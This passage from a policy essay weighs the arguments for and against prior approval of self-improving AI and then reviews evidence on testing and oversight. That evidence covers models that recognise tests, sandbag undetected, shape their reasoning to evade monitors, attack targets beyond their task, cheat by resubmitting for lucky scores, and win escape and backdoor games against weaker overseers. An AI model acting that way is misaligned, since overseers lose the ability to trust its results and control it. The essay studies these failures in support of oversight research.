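Opponents of prior approval would let the developer build M2 without asking the public or anyone else. Some think the danger of AI lies mainly in how people use it. Others accept that M2 itself might be dangerous but doubt that officials could write good rules for it, or fear that China will build such a system first if American companies wait. Developers add the practical argument that a company that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals without making anybody safer. This argument also counts against every other standard.

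### Risk that arises in use

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They mean that people should not treat AI as something like a separate species. They still consider it important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

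In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Many steps lie between a gain in capability and its effects on society, so people have many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even for AI that improves itself. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as expecting the same of recursive self-improvement.

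This argument is strong for a model that affects no one until hospitals or banks adopt it, but much weaker for M2, whose first user would be its own developer. The developer already has the computers and staff, and could start using M2 to develop M3 on the day M2's training ended.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against licences and release approvals in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They consider a government action more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it restricts people because of undemonstrated harms, burdens people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They also doubt that such controls would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match the best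 models within months.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could help hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software faults. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

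Resilience is a good defence against criminals who misuse a released model. It is less useful against a fault that M2 plants in M3, because nobody outside the company would know what to defend against. The complaint about burdening the wrong people also fits misuse better than it fits M2, because the developer would be directly responsible if M2 escaped during training.

Their latest essay in AI as Normal Technology, written after Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier, accepts more duties. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies govern themselves, and see these standards as a key way to pace the frontier. They argue that control methods known at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra spending would do more good on control than on alignment.

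They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they think the attack supports their expectation that problems will show up gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

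The admission about development matters for authorisation because, if a model can attack another company before its release, a rule that starts at deployment starts too late. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept organisational standards that apply from the first day of training and still oppose a licence. The remaining disagreement would be over whether someone must check compliance before the developer begins.

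### Rules that officials may be unable to write

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is less sure that AI will stay normal. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he considered a range of outcomes from automating AI research. The slowest was noticeably better models every one or two months, and the fastest was something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years.

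Ball nevertheless opposed government safety standards for frontier models "at this time". He doubted that officials could design standards better than the developers' existing practices, and thought trying would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable, so early rules might soon be outdated. He concluded that the best available option was to trust the developers, though not blindly.

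He therefore supported laws that make developers publish their safety plans, including their plans for risks from models that only employees use. But he criticised these laws because nobody checks whether a company follows its plan, which he compared to making Walmart publish its accounts without an auditor. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a campaign group accused the company of breaking California's law, and no trusted body could settle the dispute.

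Ball proposed private verification under federal oversight. Expert organisations would check whether developers keep their promises, and would report the results publicly and privately. An insurer could require a developer to pass verification before covering some of its legal liability, so the system could start without a new law. Ball warned that verifiers might come to serve the industry or reduce their work to box-ticking. He also disclosed that he advised a company that insures AI risks and held a small stake in it.

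This proposal deals with broken promises better than with weak ones. M2's developer would pass if it promised only to run two tests and then ran them. Ball hoped that verifiers would help the industry write better standards over time, but M2 might arrive before those standards exist.

Since July Ball has worked for OpenAI, where he leads a team whose subjects include recursive self-improvement (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* (2026)). In a lecture on 22 October he urged people to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). A hostile opinion piece, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, describes him as wanting clearer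 limits on the power of AI systems, agreed between government and industry. He reportedly feared that direct regulation would drive development underground. If that account is fair, Ball still distrusts direct rules but now accepts that some systems should not be built.

### Winning first

President Trump objects to waiting on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This argument does not depend on AI being safe or on officials being incompetent. The best case for it is that American safety standards will not bind a Chinese developer, so a country that cares about a standard must stay ahead to have any influence.

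The administration accepts some duties, as long as they are voluntary. It promoted the White House accord and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin describes Trump as strongly against pacing or any binding regulation. After November's elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A strong law would therefore need dozens of Republican votes.

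Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Someone who wants America to win has good reason to support this condition on training, because building M2 first gives the United States very little lead if China can copy its weights.

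### Why a company might not wait alone

Many people who build AI say they would like to go more slowly. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark writes that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists. A reader of AI industry critic Marcus's newsletter quotes a company's warning, made in a post, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The reader calls this warning self-serving, which it is, but it could still be true.

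The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) explains why the pressure not to pause may grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. But if a competitor had automated all its research, it might do several months' worth of work in that time. A developer that paused would then fall furthest behind when the systems were most dangerous.

The argument combines a claim about business with a claim about safety. If an equally careful rival overtakes M2's developer, the developer's shareholders lose money but the public is no worse off. The public loses only if the rival is both close behind and less careful. Racing can also make all the competitors less careful. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

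### Two parties and one decision

Conitzer tests the argument with a simple game. Two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 and gives the other party none. Each start also causes both parties the same expected damage, *r* (the average over possible outcomes).

Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two starts are twice as harmful as one:

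- If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*.
- If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*.
- If neither starts, both get 0.

Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. With *r* = 1/4, both start and each ends up with 1/2, so the race benefits them both. With *r* = 3/4, starting still adds 1/4 to a party's own result, so both start and each ends up with −1/2, when both could have had 0 by waiting. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. With *r* = 3/2, starting lowers a party's own result by 1/2, so even selfish parties wait.

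Now suppose that the danger is entirely shared. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no damage. With *r* = 3/2, the results are as follows, with the developer's first in each pair:

| | Rival starts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **Developer waits** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

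If both rivals are waiting, neither has a reason to start, because starting alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −1/2. If both have started, neither has a reason to stop alone, because that would lower its payoff from −1/2 to −3/2. Waiting and racing are therefore both stable, although waiting is better for everyone.

Conitzer compares the argument from rivals to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy candles too. He finds it odd that they would end up in this position, since neither has to light a candle. His best explanation is that they grew used to small candles, and now only very large ones are available.

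If the rival starts with probability *q*, waiting gives the developer −(3/2)*q* on average, while starting gives it −1/2 whatever *q* is. Waiting is therefore better if *q* is below 1/3. With *r* = 10, waiting is better if *q* is below 9/10. The more dangerous the project, the less a developer needs to trust its rival for waiting to make sense.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. Suppose a second start adds a fraction *s* of the first one's damage. After a rival has started, a developer that joins in gains 1 and loses *s* × *r*. With *r* = 3/2, it should join if *s* is a half (a loss of 0.75) but stay out if *s* is four-fifths (a loss of 1.2). So "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to build M2 only if M2 would add little danger, and the developer would need evidence for that too.

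The game gives both projects the same *r*, so it leaves out the claim that companies rely on most, that their own version would be safer than a rival's. It also treats the decision as a single press of a button, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down. Nobody knows the value of *r*. Conitzer says most people at the FAR.AI event would have put it far above 3/2, but he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to call the process safe.

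### What companies did under pressure

Companies have rewritten their promises with rivals in mind. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a clause that let the company adjust its requirements if a rival was less careful. Rodriguez fairly sums this up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", though the clause permits but does not require a change.

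Both companies nevertheless held back work later in 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | A few weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | After an incident on 20 September | 11 days |
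| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Global News reports that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

Anthropic's delay is the most informative, because the company says that no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's explanation that the company had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than it then had. The delay will continue if the company is not satisfied by January. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many things can move a share price in one day,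 but investors clearly did not panic.

These cases disprove the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. They cannot show that a company would wait for a year, or when a rival was about to overtake it. They also do not show that the pauses made the models safe. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The companies also chose when to stop and when to resume.

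Critics consider the voluntary measures trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he ought to stop. If Häggström is right about the danger, a six-week delay is also far too short.

### Making it less costly to wait

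The size of a developer's lead determines how long it can wait without being overtaken. Amodei estimates that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. For short delays, the main competitive threat therefore comes from other American companies. An agreement among them would remove most of the competitive risk without China's consent, but a delay of several years would need an international agreement.

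The leading companies have taken first steps toward coordination. Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wants competitors to examine one another's models before release, and that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-wide body to test them. None of these commitments or proposals yet obliges a company to wait when the others do.

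Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the policy. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. His evidence is his own experience, but Altman's promise on evaluators shows that a rival will sometimes copy a safeguard.

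Verification helps in a different way, because it can lower the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will start. In the game with shared danger, the developer should wait if that estimate is below one in three. A promise alone might not bring it that low, but an evaluator inside the rival company could. The evaluator would have to report quickly, because a warning would be useless once M2's rival had been built.

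Liability can make waiting worthwhile even without trust. Suppose each party in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with *r* = 3/4, must pay for the damage it does to the other. A party that starts now gains 1, suffers 3/4 itself and pays 3/4, for a net result of −1/2. A party that waits gets 0, because the other compensates it for any harm. Both would therefore wait. However, a company can pay for a hacked website but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills the people it owes.

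Insurance would partly solve this, because an insurer has to judge the risk before anything goes wrong. If M2's developer could not afford to operate without cover, and no insurer would cover it until a verifier was satisfied, the developer would in practice need prior approval, though from a private company.

### What M2's developer would have to do

Narayanan and Kapoor would not make the developer apply for a licence. They would instead require it to keep M2 under control from the start of training, follow recognised standards for running the company, and pay for harm its agents caused. Most of the evidence would concern monitoring and the organisation rather than M2's aims, but staff would still need to know whether barriers that held M1 would hold M2.

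Under Ball's February proposal, the developer would publish its plan for M2, including how it would manage M2's work on M3. A private verifier would check that the developer kept its promises. If the verifier found a broken promise, it could tell the public and the government, but it could not stop the training unless an insurer or a court acted on the finding.

The Trump administration would ask the developer to honour the voluntary accord and stay ahead of China. To stay ahead, the developer would have to secure its computers well enough to stop anyone from stealing M2.

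A developer that relies on the argument from rivals should have to prove its premises. It would need to name the competitor, estimate how far behind that competitor is, and explain why M2 would add little danger to what the competitor was already doing. It should also promise in advance to wait if its rivals verifiably waited too, because refusing would mean that competition was not its real reason for going ahead.

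## Whether tests and weaker overseers can judge a stronger system

A safety case, a verdict from M1, an agency's approval and a private verifier's report all depend on people and weaker models being able to tell a dangerous system from a safe one. Supporters of a ban doubt that they can. The best evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and from experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system.

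### How much a pass proves

Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that M2 is misaligned, and that an aligned M2 would pass their tests 95% of the time. What they learn from a pass depends on *f*, the chance that a misaligned M2 would pass too:

P(misaligned, given a pass) = 0.1*f* / (0.1*f* + 0.9 × 0.95).

If *f* is 20%, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2.3%. If *f* is 90%, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9.5%, so the staff learn almost nothing from it.

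A failed test also becomes less informative as *f* rises. It raises the probability of misalignment to 64% when *f* is 20%, but only to 18% when *f* is 90%, because most failures would then come from aligned models that made mistakes.

More tests help if a misaligned M2 could pass each one only by luck. A second, unrelated test with the same pass rates would lower the 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if M2 passed the first test by recognising it, it would probably recognise the second too, and the figure would stay above 2%. The staff cannot work out *f* from M2's results, since they don't know whether M2 is misaligned. They have to estimate *f* from what researchers know about how models behave in tests.

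### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It can raise *f*, because a misaligned model that knows it is in a test has a reason to behave well. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a rise in models' awareness that they are being tested, from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He also reports experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. Some of the good behaviour in tests therefore depends on the model knowing it is being tested.

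OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often Astra showed awareness of being tested in two settings. In the first, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had already given to AI models and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. In the second, Apollo spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the very high setting.

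Astra behaved much better than Sol in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testers had little time. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes in a forum post.

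A rough calculation shows why awareness at this level matters. Suppose a misaligned M2 recognises half of its tests and passes all of those, but passes only 20% of the rest. Then *f* is 60%, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 6.6%. This assumes that M2 behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a model may mention a test without changing its behaviour.

Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the simulated coding tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore does not account for the improvement.

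A model's awareness that it is being tested can also be missing from its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a behavioural audit that examined the model's internal activity as well as its output. Internal signals suggested awareness that the output did not mention in 6.5% of turns, while the output mentioned awareness in 1.1%. Someone who read only the output would have found about one in seven of the clear cases. Anthropic still considered awareness rare enough, alongside its other evidence, to say that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well.

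These percentages are hard to compare across tests. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a version of GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 43% of samples in an earlier round of Apollo's testing, well above the 27.7% in the later comparison. Awareness depends on how artificial the test looks, so more realistic tests can reduce it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), by researchers working with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested four models from 2025 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage of safety research, and the models could not reliably tell records of these simulations from records of real use. This is encouraging, but M2 may be better than those models at noticing small errors in a simulation.

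### Two testers, opposite rankings

Tests of whether Astra keeps to its assigned task have produced conflicting results. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this scenario, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

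UK AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI reported on 28 September that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models, whereas Astra had appeared safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test.

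Both results could be correct, because a model can learn to leave one kind of forbidden target alone without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI acknowledges that finding no attacks in its test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. A perfect score on one test would therefore be weak evidence of how M2 would behave in even a slightly different situation.

Evaluation awareness could also have made Astra look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether the institute's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going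 beyond their task.

Outside testers also work under constraints. UK AISI did not have time to complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. The estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on METR's scoring choices. UK AISI had similar difficulty measuring ability, and found cheating in all its tests of hacking skill. An agency that judged M2 would need more than three days and the right to publish results that the developer disliked.

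### Reasoning that monitors cannot rely on

If M2 can recognise tests, the developer might learn more from monitoring it at work than from testing it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI measured it by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done and checking the answers.

Monitors that saw everything did worse overall with Astra than with Sol. This result matters most because OpenAI monitors Astra this way in practice. Monitors that saw only the model's reasoning also generally detected less with Astra, although the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra.

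OpenAI also tested how far Astra could control its written reasoning. Researchers gave each model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to do so without being asked, so a monitor has less reason to trust that reasoning.

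UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put Astra's time at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

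OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave and hide it, to see what monitors would miss:

- **Sabotage.** Astra had to carry out a forbidden task while doing ordinary work on a copy of OpenAI's systems. A specialised monitor that saw everything caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's working monitoring system sometimes failed to rate an attempt as serious enough to alert the security team.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** Astra had to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.
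- **Hidden calculation.** Astra had to solve a hard mathematics problem in secret while writing software. A monitor that saw everything always noticed.

OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. It had told Astra to underperform, so the result shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But the result matters for any rule that relies on capability thresholds, because a developer can trust a finding that a model is below a threshold only if the model was trying its best. OpenAI made such a finding when it determined that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

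The hidden-calculation result is more reassuring because it suggests that Astra cannot yet conceal a plan that requires long reasoning. This protection will shrink as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, and Astra can already do a substantial amount, equivalent to half an hour of human mathematical work.

UK AISI said that Astra's abilities could enable it to evade monitoring, but had not directly tested whether it succeeds and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI released the model because its alignment tests showed Astra respecting restrictions more often than Sol. The company considers alignment the main protection and says nothing can substitute for it. This principle is reasonable, but it gives weaker support for releasing Astra, because the case for relying less on monitoring comes from tests that Astra often recognises as tests. OpenAI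 also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit, which the system card does not give, unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI researchers tried in 2023 to study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the human. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then asked how much of the difference between the two models the student recovered:

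recovered share = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, students usually did better than their teachers, so they were not simply copying their teachers' mistakes. They did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

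The experiment gives some reason to hope that M2 could learn what people mean from imperfect instruction. But its students had no aims that conflicted with the teacher's, so it could not show whether a student that understood the instruction would still choose not to follow it.

### Guards against stronger opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied oversight as a contest. A "Guard" tries to catch or stop a usually more capable "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A Guard with score *G* beats a Houdini with score *H* with probability

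1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. The researchers used a public chatbot ranking as a measure of general ability, had many pairs of models play four games, and worked out how skill at each role rose with general ability. They then used these trends to predict how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini, the model being overseen, were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

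| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers | Identifies it and votes it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program | Spots the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

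The 51.7% for debate is far higher than the other results but barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The trend is more promising. Judges improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three sets of questions and largely failed on a fourth. Engels and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 in which interacting with a stronger model could improve a judge's accuracy.

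In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot, so the result is less worrying than it sounds.

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain of generations that vet one another, in which every step must succeed. In their model, whether smaller steps help depends on how large an advantage the Guard has over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability, crossing a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, perhaps because it can see everything the Houdini does, one step succeeds 50%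 of the time, and two succeed 76% each, or 58% together. Using three steps would lower the total to about 56%.

Having M1 vet M2 in small stages therefore makes sense only if M1 starts with an advantage as an overseer. The developer could provide one by giving M1 the full record of M2, many copies to work with, and plenty of time.

The four games are simple, and the models were playing assigned roles. Engels and colleagues point out that pretending to escape is very different from escaping, and that many of the planted faults would be obvious to a person. The paper's success rates are projections from fitted lines, so they don't measure the chance that M2 would escape.

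OpenAI's standard monitorability tests of Astra include a more realistic case, in which the overseer was GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model of the previous generation. Even with the full record, Sol generally judged Astra's behaviour less accurately than its own. Its oversight was still useful, but a gap of one generation made it less accurate.

### AI systems that repair known faults

Overseers could also let AI systems repair a model's faults and then check the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten failures that public tests can measure: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, obeying disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in data.

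For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so an AI could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting another. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

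The best methods improved the models on all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In audits with longer conversations, the improved models did better than the original model in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. AI runs that began from a human idea did no better than runs that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI systems could keep trying. Each AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The experiment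 does show that AI systems can search for fixes cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

In most of the study a strong model repaired much weaker ones, which is the opposite of M1 working on M2. In one experiment that came closer, Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general capability index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But the gap in capability was very small, and Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose its best solution, so the 65% may overstate how well aligned the early version was.

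A monitor also found the AI systems doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

Success on ten known failures gives limited assurance about M2, because AI researchers work by improving a test score. If M2 has a fault that nobody has thought of, no test measures it, and fixes for known faults will not necessarily remove it. When Chen and colleagues let the AI researchers improve only one test of a failure, the improvement did not generalise to other tests of the same failure. A fix would have to generalise much further to remove a different kind of failure. Repairing one fault can also make another worse.

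Some faults may appear only after days of work, so every attempt to repair them would be slow. Others may be too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from the record of earlier generations. That could help if M2's faults develop from M1's, but a forecaster trained only on weaker models has no examples of faults that first become possible at M2's level. In a paper that Chen and colleagues cite, Bowkis and co-authors argue that automated alignment research is dangerous on such hard-to-judge problems because people's own errors let the AI's errors go unnoticed.

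### Which results favour which standard

Monitors that saw Astra's full record caught nearly all of its sabotage, which gives some support to developers who favour safety cases. A case built on that kind of monitoring might hold for a system only slightly more capable than Astra. A case that relied on M2's inability to do harm would be much weaker, because Astra can hide deliberate underperformance well. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 supports vetting by the previous generation, as long as each step is as small as that one.

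UK AISI found behaviour that the developer's own test had missed, which supports requiring outside approval. Apollo had three days for its testing, which is a reason to give outside testers more time. Opponents of licensing can reasonably say that voluntary testing found these problems while people could still respond. The strongest argument for a ban is that Apollo declined to draw conclusions from Astra's good behaviour, since such doubt will grow if more capable models recognise more tests. The same doubt strengthens the case for wanting a proof, though none of these experiments brings one closer.

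A large blind trial could help settle the disagreement by measuring *f*. One team would train several hundred models, half of them with a hidden harmful aim, and would include some kinds of fault that nobody had built a test for. A second team, helped by weaker models, would try to identify which models had a harmful aim. The organisers would vary how much more capable the tested models were than the overseers, how long the overseers had, and how easily the models could recognise a test.

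If the overseers caught all of 100 harmful models, the organisers could be 95% confident that *f* was below about 3% for models of that kind. Even if *f* were 3%, a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to less than 0.4%. Results like that across a wide gap in ability would favour safety cases and vetting by M1. If *f* rose with the gap but fell when the overseers had more time, waiting periods would be worth the delay. If *f* rose with the gap and extra time made no difference, the case for a ban would be much stronger. If the overseers caught only the kinds of fault they already had tests for, their success would be a poor reason to approve M2.

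The trial would still leave some doubt, because a harmful aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. The hidden models would also have to be weaker than M2, so the developer would be extrapolating the trend beyond what the trial measured.

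## Building a successor compared with modifying oneself

Overseers can test a successor (M2) only if it is a finished system separate from the current one (M1). But M1 could also become more capable by changing itself, for example by rewriting the software that connects it to its tools or retraining its own weights. If the rules covered only separate successors, a developer could avoid them by calling M2 an update to M1.

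### Why formal work treats the two alike

When a program rewrites itself, the old code stops and the new code makes the next decision. In mathematical terms, this is much the same as starting a successor and switching oneself off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, build this into their model. At each step the agent chooses a pair:

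(what to do in the world, which policy to follow next).

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything the agent has observed. An agent choosing its next policy can keep the current one and remain unchanged, or choose a different one and in effect appoint a successor. Either way, it has to consider whether the policy it chooses will serve its goals.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A program that learns chess by a fixed method will play differently as it learns, but it still follows one policy, because the method is part of that policy. The distinction is useful for authorisation because permission to train M1 by one method should not extend to a method that M1 invents for itself.

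### Four practical differences

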